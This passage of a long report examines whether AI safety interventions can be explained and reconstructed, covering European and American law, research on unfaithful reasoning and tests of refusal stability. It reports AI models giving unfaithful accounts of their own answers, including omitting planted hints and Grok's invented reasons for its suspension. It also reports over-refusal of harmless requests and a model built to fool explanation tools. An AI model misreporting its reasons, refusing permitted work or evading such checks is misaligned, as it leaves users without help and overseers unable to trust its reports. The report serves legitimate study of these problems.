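- how the user can complain or go to court.

The day after the GDPR ruling, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) checked X's messages to Mekić against this list in his small-claims case. The automatic reply in October contained none of the listed items. X couldn't prove that Mekić had received a November email about its scanning for child abuse material, and the judge found the email far too general in any case. The January letter named the post but didn't tell him how to complain. X cited the enormous number of posts on its platform in its defence, but the judge replied that the law requires more of large platforms.

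Mekić gained little from this part of the case. The judge found that X had broken Article 17 but refused to declare its conduct unlawful, because Mekić now knew the reasons and hadn't shown any harm. X also didn't have to tell him how to complain, since he had already sued. A company can thus hold back its reasons until a user sues, then supply them and avoid such a declaration.

A chatbot doesn't fit Article 17 neatly. It stores conversations, and some services let users publish shared chats or assistants of their own, so parts of it may well count as hosting. But a refusal withholds the model's text rather than anything the user wrote. Suspending an account fits much better, because the article names it expressly. The article also covers partial suspension of the service, which might include keeping a user on the weaker model for weeks.

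The provider would have another defense to a claim about a switch. Article 17 covers restrictions imposed because the content is illegal or breaks the terms. A provider with a wide safety margin can say that it flagged the programmer's request as a precaution and never thought it was illegal or broke the terms. This defense gets stronger as the provider deliberately blocks more harmless requests. Mekić's harmless post did fall under the article, but X had restricted it as a possible violation of its rules.

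The EU also places extra duties, such as outside audits, on platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Designation has limited effect on the three kinds of intervention, because Article 17 already covers hosting services of every size and being designated a very large search engine doesn't make a service a host.

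### California, Colorado and the UK

California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decision-making, and businesses that already use such technology must comply by January 1, 2027. They must explain, on request, how the technology reached a decision about a person. But the rules apply only to significant decisions, defined as those that provide or deny loans and other financial services, housing, education, jobs or health care. Access to a chatbot isn't on the list. Suspending the tester's account might make him lose work, but the provider hasn't denied him a job.

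The rules also let a business withhold trade secrets and information that would weaken its ability to detect security incidents, resist malicious or illegal actions, or protect people's physical safety. An employer that used an AI service to rank applicants would owe them an explanation, but it might use this exception to leave out the part about a safety classifier.

Colorado's Privacy Act, in force since 2023, lets people opt out of profiling that leads to decisions in similar fields or about access to "essential goods or services". The tester could argue that an AI model has become essential to his trade, but a court would have to read that phrase very broadly to cover a tool with several competitors. The state's amended AI law, which lets bank customers see the data behind a refusal, takes effect in January and also targets consequential decisions in areas such as lending and employment.

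The UK has kept the European threshold but loosened its other rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, companies may make most significant decisions automatically if they give people information about those decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The law counts a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so it would cover decisions with only symbolic human review, which the Dutch judges found at Uber. The tester could rely on these safeguards if losing the account affected him as much as a legal decision would, but the programmer could not, because losing ten minutes is too minor an effect.

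### Undisclosed downgrades and Apple's iPhones

Consumer law concerns what the customer bought, so it can cover a switch to a weaker model even when no one has made a decision about a person. Apple's slowing of older iPhones is the best-known precedent. In early 2017 Apple released an update that slowed some iPhones with worn batteries to stop them from shutting down unexpectedly. Owners noticed only that their phones had become slow. Apple confirmed the practice that December, after a developer of testing software published measurements that pointed to it.

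French authorities fined Apple €25 million in 2020 for not telling iPhone owners that software updates could slow their phones. Italy had already fined it €10 million, partly for pushing owners to install the updates without adequate warning. In the United States, Apple agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a class action and $113 million to settle with state attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing.

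Apple had a reasonable purpose, as an AI provider does when it weakens an answer that might help an attacker. The problem in France was that Apple didn't tell customers, and some bought a new phone when a new battery would have been enough. A programmer who gets a secretly weakened answer may similarly waste a day on a bad fix, or pay for a more expensive plan that wouldn't help. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 carried this risk.

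The precedent is limited because the American cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on whether a good technical reason excuses not telling customers. Apple's customers also had no warning when they bought their phones, while an AI provider can state in advance that it sometimes uses another model. EU rules on digital services let a trader change a continuing service if the contract gives a valid reason and the trader informs the consumer clearly. If the change does more than minor harm, the consumer can usually cancel. A provider that describes its fallbacks and labels each one should satisfy such rules without explaining why any particular request was flagged. These protections are for consumers, so they may not cover a programmer whose employer pays for the service.

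Mekić's contract claim shows that terms of service don't always protect a provider. He paid for a premium account, and X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time, for any reason and without notice. The judge held that these terms were unfair to a consumer and that X couldn't rely on them. X had failed to deliver what he paid for, and preventing child abuse couldn't justify that failure because his post had nothing to do with child abuse. The court awarded him $1.87, his subscription fee for the days in question. It also ordered X to set up a contact point where he could reach it quickly, with a penalty of €100 for each day it didn't comply.

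An AI provider would have a better defense than X if its terms described the fallback, the reasons for using it and the model that takes over, because the judge objected only to an unlimited power to restrict a service. Users' agreement to the terms is a weak defense for a provider that reserves the right to do anything.

### What a test case would have to decide

The tester would be a better claimant than the programmer. Suppose he lives in Amsterdam and pays for his own subscription. The provider suspends his account after thirty automatic flags, tells him only that he broke its policy on cyber harm, and rejects his appeal within a minute. He sues under the GDPR and the DSA, and asks for a refund.

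The court would first have to decide whether to treat the flags as thirty separate, unimportant judgments about texts or the suspension as one judgment about a man and his work. It would also have to decide how much he must depend on the service. The judge in Mekić's case didn't ask whether Mekić could have promoted himself on another network, but a provider would surely argue that a tester can subscribe to a rival's model the same day.

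The one-minute appeal raises the question of human involvement. If the provider showed that an employee saw the case, the court would still ask, under the Uber ruling, what that person read and whether they had the authority and time to reach a different result. For the DSA claim, the court would have to decide whether a service that stores his conversations is a host, and whether the provider believed he had broken its terms or only preferred not to take the risk.

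The tester could ask for less than his opponents fear: the dates of the flags, the requests involved, the rule he supposedly broke and the factors that counted most, but not the threshold or the weights. The provider would then have to show what harm disclosing each item would do, and the judges could read the disputed material themselves, as they did with X's notes. An American court reviewing a statute that required the same disclosures would ask how much they burden the provider's speech, and would probably be more willing to uphold a requirement to give the dates than one to give a "thorough rationale".

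The provider might also answer that it has nothing more to disclose. It can produce thirty scores, but its engineers don't know which features of the requests led to them. In the Dutch cases, by contrast, X could point to a word in a post, and Uber had at least accused its drivers of fraud. A judge would need to know whether anyone can truthfully name the factors behind the AI provider's scores before ordering the provider to do so.

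## Can anyone say truly why a safety system acted?

To find out why the safety system acted, the judge in the tester's case could ask the chat model, the provider's engineers, or separate software that explains other models' results. Each has access to different information and can give an answer that sounds right, but only experiments can show whether that answer is faithful.

### A chat model that never saw the flag

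Most users would ask the chatbot. Anthropic's help page for its Opus 5 models says the classifiers that protect the model's internal reasoning don't affect conversational questions such as "why did you do that?", so the programmer would probably get a reply.

The reply may be made up. A chat model generates text from the text it receives, which here includes her question, the crash report and the provider's standing instructions. Separate software computed the score of 0.62 and compared it with the threshold. Unless the provider adds that result to the conversation, the model cannot base its answer on it. This applies even to the probe, because it calculates its result outside the model.

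When a classifier refuses a request before any output, the reply is empty, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. The category and the one-sentence explanation arrive in separate fields for the developer's software to read. After a fallback, the programmer would also be questioning the weaker model, which had not refused her request. It might answer that it refused nothing, which would confuse her. Or it might offer a reasonable guess that she could have made herself, such as that files that trigger crashes can help attackers, which would be partly right in her case.

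After a classifier flags a message and the conversation falls back to a weaker model, Anthropic's programming interface can send later requests to that model for about an hour without trying the stronger one. The weaker model answers those requests because of the earlier flag. An explanation that cited something dangerous in the latest message might sound plausible, but it would be false.

Something similar happened in public in August 2025, when the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, when users asked Grok why, it variously blamed its own statements about genocide in Gaza, technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and answers that users had reported as incorrect. Musk said Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". X gave no official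 explanation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any of Grok's answers was right.

Many refusals come from the chat model itself. Anthropic distinguishes these from classifier blocks, although developers see both marked as refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the wording of refusals, models declined 77% of a set of mostly harmful requests in their own words, and a safety filter blocked another 2%. The reasons the models gave varied considerably from one to another. When a model refused, it at least took part in the decision, so it might be able to report the reason.

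### What models admit about planted hints

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers test its explanations by introducing a reason themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

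Miles Turpin and colleagues did an early version of this in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

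Those models are old, and newer ones write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length doesn't indicate that the reasoning is honest.

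The largest replication so far gives higher figures. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, using the same six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Judging the same cases by a different method raised the overall figure to 82.6%, so these percentages depend on the judging method as well as the model.

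The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

These figures cover the models' reasoning, which users often can't read. Anthropic offers developers a summary instead. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. Models followed a misleading hint in 10,506 cases. They mentioned it in the final answer in about 33% of these, only in the reasoning in 55%, and nowhere in 12%. A word search misses paraphrases, so the split is approximate, but the gap between reasoning and answers is too large for missed paraphrases to explain fully. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

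Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a good objection to these tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that an explanation that omits a hint can be incomplete without being false. They had small models explain each answer many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in formatting or data tags. Many of the explanations that failed the hint test, more than half in some models, also passed other measures of faithfulness.

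The objection matters to researchers who want to know how models work, but it matters less to the programmer, who gets one explanation instead of 16 and needs it to mention the stranger's comment.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows what influenced its answer, but less often when the influence comes from material the user didn't write. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated an experiment on eleven models, with hints written as puzzles. The models tended to work through the puzzle in their written reasoning, even when they could have solved it without writing out the steps. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models clues to a user's opinions and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 recorded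 this less often when a clue came through a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably reduce it.

If a coding assistant had fetched the programmer's crash report for her, the stranger's comment would have been material of this kind. She would have most needed to hear about the comment in that case, but a model would have been less likely to mention it.

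### Predicting refusals

A model that understood its own refusals should be able to predict them. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested this with 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each worded three ways. A model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

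| Model | All requests | Predictions made with confidence 5 | Requests it refused 20–40% of the time | Requests it refused 60–80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 66.0 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 76.3 | 55.6 | 66.7 |

Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest confidence rating to about 85% of its predictions. Out of 1,000 predictions, 146 would get a lower rating, and about 28 of those, or nearly one in five, would be wrong, so its lower ratings are informative. Llama's confidence ratings are misleading, because its most confident predictions were less accurate than its predictions overall. GPT-5.2 was also overconfident, giving the top rating to 80% of the predictions it got wrong.

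All four models did much worse on borderline requests, which are the ones people argue about and want explained. The programmer's request is borderline, and even the best model got more than one in five predictions wrong on requests of this kind.

Predicting a refusal is also easier than explaining it. Someone who has read a provider's usage policy could predict many refusals without knowing how the model produces them. The experiment covered the models' own refusals, so accurate predictions there are no evidence that a model can predict the decisions of a separate classifier, whose threshold the provider may have changed the day before.

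Developers might train models to explain themselves better. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports an attempt at this for refusals. The researchers changed the instructions that set the model's role, such as by telling it that the user ran a children's homework program, and trained it to predict the effect. Changes that turned an answer into a refusal were so rare in the training data that the model never learned to predict them.

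### Reasons that arrive after the refusal

Refusal training may itself cause a model's stated reason for refusing to differ from the actual cause. A typical training example begins with a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a rationale. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four models on the same examples with and without the stock phrase. A Llama model answered 39% of a set of harmless but alarmingly worded questions after training on both parts, and 71% after training on the rationale alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

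Kim and Kim give the example of a question about how to blow up a balloon. The model trained with the stock phrase declined, saying it couldn't help with anything "that could potentially cause harm or damage". That reason is clear, but it doesn't apply to inflating a balloon. Their analysis suggests that the stock phrases teach models to react to surface wording such as "blow up". If so, the danger the model cited played no part in its refusal.

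Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked inside models for the difference between refusals that mean "I don't know" and refusals that mean "I shouldn't say". They wrote 213 sets of matched prompts. Each set contained a question about something that doesn't exist, a request for something harmful, and two harmless prompts with nearly the same wording. They then measured how a model's activations differed between each refused prompt and its harmless counterpart.

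Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety produced similar changes inside the six models tested. Their similarity peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The signal that distinguished them stayed near zero through most of a model's layers and became clear only in the last few. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. When they artificially strengthened the signal specific to one reason, the wording of the refusal shifted toward that reason.

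The models were small and the prompts carefully matched, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. But it suggests how a broad reason can be true while the details are not. The models had distinct internal signals for ignorance and danger, so "I refused for safety reasons" can describe a real signal. A detailed explanation of which danger it was, and why it outweighed the user's purpose, needs much more evidence.

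### Feature attribution on the programmer's request

Explanation tools don't rely on the model's own account. The most common kind, feature attribution, divides a score among the parts of the input. The simplest method removes one part at a time, as the provider did for the programmer's short notice. SHAP, a more elaborate method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together.

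The two parts that mattered most in the provider's test were the request for the crash file and the stranger's comment. Removing the request lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.41, and removing the comment instead lowered it to 0.47. Suppose removing both lowers it to 0.38. SHAP measures how much each part adds to the score when it is added first and when it is added second, then averages the two amounts.

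| Part | Added first | Added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the file | 0.47 − 0.38 = 0.09 | 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Stranger's comment | 0.41 − 0.38 = 0.03 | 0.62 − 0.47 = 0.15 | 0.09 |

SHAP's averages add up to 0.24, which is how much the two parts together raise the score. Removing one part at a time gave figures of 0.21 and 0.15, which add up to 0.36, because each part raises the score more when the other is there. SHAP's figures are therefore better for dividing up responsibility, while the removal figures are better for telling the programmer what to delete, since deleting either part would bring the score under 0.50.

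With ten parts, SHAP needs scores for 1,024 versions of the text, and with twenty parts it needs more than a million. Practical tools score a sample of versions and estimate the rest. The engineers also have to decide what "without" means. If they replace each part with bland text of the same length instead of deleting it, the score might fall to 0.46 without the request and to 0.42 without the comment, which would make the comment the main reason. The engineers could honestly use either method, and neither is obviously the right one.

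*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three attribution methods on refusals by a small Llama model. SHAP identified the words that caused a refusal with 0.82 accuracy. Integrated Gradients, which tracks the score as the input changes gradually from a neutral starting point to the real text, scored 0.76, and feature ablation, which removes parts of the text, scored 0.71. False refusals in such tests often come from a single alarming word, such as "bomb". The programmer's request has no such word, so these methods would probably do worse on it.

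### Tools that researchers fooled, and tools that disagreed

Attribution tools work by feeding a model altered inputs, and a dishonest company can exploit this. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a model that judged criminal defendants by race alone when a record looked real, but switched to an irrelevant factor when the record looked like the artificial ones that explanation tools generate. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's results for many altered inputs, mostly attributed the decisions to the irrelevant factor and missed race. SHAP, another attribution tool, was also fooled, though less easily.

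Something similar could happen even if an AI provider didn't cheat. Deleting pieces of a crash report produces broken text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier's scores for that text may show little about how it scores real requests.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to the same predictions and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. They also interviewed data scientists who used such methods. Most had encountered these disagreements, and many resolved them by choosing the method they liked or knew best. A provider could likewise choose a method that attributes a safety system's action to the user's wording.

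The tools do better on credit models. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, and researchers at Stanford tried tools from seven companies, along with free ones, on models that ranged from simple to complex. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested whether the reasons a tool gave for a refusal were connected with the model's decision. The researchers changed the factors the tool had named and checked whether the applicant's predicted risk fell more than when they changed other factors. Some tools passed, even with complex models, but no tool was best at everything.

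That is encouraging for lenders, and it weakens the claim that complex models can't be explained at all. Researchers can use the same method on safety classifiers, changing the named reason and comparing the effect with that of other changes. But the result doesn't carry over directly, because it is easy to replace an applicant's income with a realistic alternative and harder to do so for a sentence in a crash report.

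### Turning internal activity into words

Researchers also try to read a model's activations directly, and have sometimes found that a model's account of itself was false. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits from column to column. The answer was correct and the explanation was clear, but the explanation left out the method the researchers had traced.

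By late 2026, several groups had tools that translate activations into text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present one, VERITAS, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. For each word of a model's reasoning, VERITAS describes how the underlying computation develops from layer to layer. A second model then uses features of those descriptions to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

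Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable, while a complete account of its mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic runs monitors based on these translations in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Such a tool can help staff decide which conversations to examine even if it is wrong fairly often, but a court that relied on one sentence from it would need a much lower error rate.

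Engineers can calculate exactly how much each activation added to the probe's score in the programmer's case, but there are thousands of activations, and most have no meaning that anyone can put into words.

### What the engineers know

The provider's engineers have information that the chat model and an attribution tool lack. They know which classifier fired, what rules they wrote for its training, and that they set a wide safety margin. They may also know of inputs outside the text. Anthropic says that its work to reduce wrongful blocks on Opus 5 includes considering "a range of account trust signals". If such a signal had contributed to the decision on the programmer's request, deleting sentences from the text would not reveal it.

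But a classifier's internal rules come from training on examples that engineers choose. The engineers don't write the rules line by line. An engineer can offer a theory about why this crash report scored 0.62, but it needs testing like anyone else's. The table sorts some statements the provider might make to the programmer by the evidence they require.

| Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Our cyber classifier flagged this exchange." | The log |
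| "We set the threshold low, so it also catches many harmless requests." | The settings and the measured error rates |
| "The classifier read the crash report as well as your question." | The log and the design of the system |
| "The comment about a break-in was a principal reason." | Experiments on the classifier |
| "The classifier concluded that you were planning an attack." | None would be enough, because it scored only the text |

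The category "cyber" is almost certainly correct, because it names the policy area of the classifier that fired. A more detailed explanation would be more useful to the programmer, but it could be wrong in more ways. This makes it harder to meet the legal demand that a company explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied". The provider can describe the procedure from its records, but it can say which features of her request mattered only if it has done the experiments. A chat model's explanation can't replace those experiments, however fluent it is.

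Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as a true account of how the model worked. Barez and colleagues looked at 1,000 recent papers on models that write out their reasoning and found that about 22% did this, either in their methods or in arguments for safety. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 40%, though there were only 35 such papers.

### A test for a faithful explanation

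A faithful explanation should let readers correctly predict what the classifier will do when the input changes. The conditions Barez and colleagues set out for a model's written reasoning also suit explanations of a classifier's decisions. The stated reasons must actually affect the result, and the explanation must not leave out any critical cause.

Suppose the provider tells the programmer that her request for the crash file was a principal reason. An examiner with access to the classifiers writes 20 natural versions of her message that ask for something else, such as advice on testing the repair. Another 20 versions keep the request and change about as many words elsewhere. Before running any of them, the examiner records the explanation's prediction that the versions without the request will pass and the others won't.

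If 18 of the 20 versions without the request pass and 19 of the 20 that keep it get flagged, the test supports the explanation. If 11 of the 20 that keep it also pass, almost any rewording might have got her through, and the provider has no good reason to single out the file. A provider that tested only the versions without the request couldn't tell these two cases apart.

The examiner should then add the same request to other harmless debugging questions and see whether their scores rise. To look for missing reasons, the examiner has to vary everything else the system used, including files, earlier messages and account signals. These tests require the version of the classifier that made the original decision, and enough repeated runs to allow for chance variation.

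Nobody could do this by hand for every flagged request. A provider could instead test the tool that writes its notices, using the same idea as the planted hints. Its engineers would train a copy of the classifier to flag a harmless phrase, such as the name of a particular file format, and run the tool on 100 texts that the copy flagged because of that phrase, so they would know the true reason in every case. If the tool named the phrase 95 times, users would have some reason to trust its notices about real requests. If it named the phrase 40 times, the provider should send users only the category, without an explanation.

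## Can a past intervention be reconstructed when outputs vary?

If an examiner reruns the programmer's request, the stronger model may answer it, but that wouldn't prove that the log of the original switch was false. The same words can get a different result because of chance, the number of other people using the service, a new version of the classifier, the user's account, or text that the user never wrote. A court has to consider all of these to establish what happened to the programmer.

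### Chance in the reply

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because its text is generated by sampling. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token.

A safety classifier usually involves no random sampling, so its score should vary less than the chat model's answers. But a system like Cunningham and colleagues' scores the reply together with the request, so the score can change when the reply does. Suppose the programmer's score of 0.62 came from a run in which the model began by writing the test file. On a second run, it begins with general advice about memory errors. The probe gives this exchange a raw score of −0.10, still high enough to trigger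 the second classifier, which gives it 0.05. The weighted sum is 0.55 × −0.10 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about −0.03, which converts to 0.49. This is just under the 0.50 threshold, so the stronger model finishes its answer.

### Eighty answers at temperature zero

Engineers can switch off sampling by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. In theory, every run should then give the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when it received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 as New York City.

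The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. One person's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

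A rounding difference might move a classifier's score from 0.6200 to 0.6201, which would matter only for a request almost exactly at the threshold. The indirect effect can be much larger. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, so the rest of the reply differs and the classifier scores a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the small programs that do the arithmetic so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds after an improvement, about 62% longer than the standard.

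According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, have since cut this overhead to about 34%. But one request for a repeatable answer may slow down every request in its batch. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), the output of a server handling 11 requests fell by 56% when just one of them required a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* proposes a method that checks tokens after generating them and redoes any that fail, so the overhead depends roughly on how much of the traffic needs repeatable answers.

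Two newer methods control the batches without changing the arithmetic. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% more output than with the rewritten programs. It works best when every request needs a repeatable result, so it might suit a safety classifier, which has to score every request. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the size and layout of the batch around a protected request, which might suit a provider that wants repeatable results only for flagged requests.

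A provider's statement that it runs in "deterministic mode" doesn't guarantee that it can repeat a past calculation exactly. *Vosti* (2026) tested such modes in SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, and found numerical mismatches in both when conditions varied, such as the batch size or whether the server reused earlier work on the same opening text. Different chips or software versions can also change the numbers, so a provider that has replaced its hardware since the event may be unable to reproduce them.

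### Updated versions and equally good classifiers

Two years after the programmer's request, the provider will almost certainly be running a different safety system. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how much an update can matter by putting the same protein design questions to successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Opus 4.5 refused harmless questions in 32.9% of runs, Opus 4.6 in 33.3% and Opus 4.7 in 76.6%. All three refused every question in the riskiest group. A researcher who got an answer from Opus 4.5 and tried to demonstrate this by asking Opus 4.7 the same question would probably fail.

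The same model name doesn't guarantee the same version either. Jordan (2026) tested nine commercial models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* and warns that eight of the names were not tied to a fixed version. Anyone who repeats the tests with those eight names will measure whatever versions the providers are running by then.

A retrained classifier may disagree with the old one about a particular text even if the two are equally accurate. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) studies this in the systems that social networks use to remove posts. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as a model's starting weights. The researchers trained models that differed only in their seeds, kept those with similar accuracy, and counted the posts on which the models disagreed.

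Suppose two classifiers each judge 1,000 posts and get 50 wrong, so both are 95% accurate. If 20 of those errors are the same, each classifier makes 30 that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 60 posts. The users who wrote those 60 posts would have got the opposite result if the company had used the other classifier.

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness* argues that such decisions violate due process because they follow from the seed and not from any rule. Since the seed can change the result, the provider can't confirm the programmer's original flag by running her request through today's classifier, however accurate it is. The stranger's comment may also have raised her score only because of the seed. If so, a complete explanation would include the fact that another, equally good version of the classifier would have let her request through.

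### Accounts and borrowed text

Anthropic considers account trust signals, so the same text could produce different results for two people. An examiner who repeats the programmer's request from a new account, or from the programmer's own account after it has collected more flags, would be testing it under different conditions.

A web page that the classifiers read in June may also have changed or disappeared by the time of a trial. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests the effect of such material by having safety models judge the same reply with and without retrieved documents attached to the question. Each of the five models changed its verdict in at least 30 cases. To repeat a decision, an examiner therefore needs a copy of everything the classifier read, not just a link to it.

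### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, 20 times each across four temperatures. Another AI model labeled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. On average, 24.9% of the prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label over five runs, depending on the model.

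Some of these flips were only between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting them as full answers lowers it to 17.8%. Other flips came from the judge labeling identical replies differently. At temperature zero, one model gave the same reply five times to 154 of the prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of those prompts. Lawyers who use an AI judge to sort hundreds of reruns should expect such errors and check whether identical replies get the same label.

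The flips were most common where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. For one model, 89% of prompts that asked for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

Larger commercial models seem steadier. Jordan took prompts outside the harmful group that a model had refused once and sent each one four more times. Depending on the model, about 2% to 14% of these prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers, although that share depends heavily on how the judges label borderline replies. The repeats covered only refusals that the models wrote themselves. In the first round of 7,664 prompts, Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and a separate classifier blocked another 794 requests. The study doesn't show how often the classifier would have allowed those requests if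 they had been sent again.

### One flag and a rate of 30%

Suppose the provider runs the programmer's request many times under the original conditions, and its system flags 30% of the runs. Her log contains one flag. If the log is genuine, it proves that the system flagged her request that day, but it shows very little about how often the system would flag the same request. A single flag could occur whether the rate was 5% or 95%.

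An expert for the other side then runs the request once, and it passes. With a flag rate of 30%, this happens 70% of the time, so it gives little reason to doubt the log. The table shows the chance that the expert sees no flag in a series of independent runs.

| Number of runs | Chance of no flag at a rate of 30% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.08% |

After nine runs without a flag, the expert could reasonably say that the flag rate is probably below 30%. But the log might still be accurate, because the classifier may have changed since then or the original flag may have been a rare event.

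Estimating how often a flag occurs takes many more runs than showing that one is possible. At the usual 95% confidence level, 6 flags in 20 runs are compatible with any rate from about 15% to 52%. With 30 flags in 100 runs, the range narrows to between 22% and 40%.

Variation also weakens counterfactual explanations. The provider's letter told the programmer that her request scored low enough to pass when rerun without the sentence about the test file. If the original request passes in 70% of runs anyway, that single result would be likely even if the sentence had no effect. The provider would have to run both versions many times, say 100 each. If it got 30 flags with the sentence and 4 without it, it could truthfully tell her that the sentence greatly raised her chance of a flag, but not that her request would have passed that day without it.

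### The event and the tendency

To explain the event, the provider has to report the text its system scored, the system's version, the score and the threshold that applied. A log can supply all of this without anyone rerunning the request. To explain the tendency, the provider has to report how often its system flags requests like hers, which takes many runs or statistics from many users.

The customers who sue the programmer's employer may need both. The log can prove that the provider's system switched models, but the court must also decide whether the switch caused the loss. If an expert gives the crash report to the stronger model 50 times and it finds the real fault 45 times, the switch probably mattered. If it finds the fault only 5 times, the employer would probably have put a faulty repair into service anyway.

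The next table compares the record that a court would want with what Anthropic documents for developers whose requests its classifiers refuse.

| What a court would need | What Anthropic's interface returns |
|---|---|
| The full text scored, including files and any partial reply | Not as one record; the partial reply is missing from some responses |
| The version of the classifier | No documented field |
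| The scores and the threshold | No documented field |
| The policy area | A category, which can be empty |
| The reason | One sentence, which can be empty and whose wording can change |
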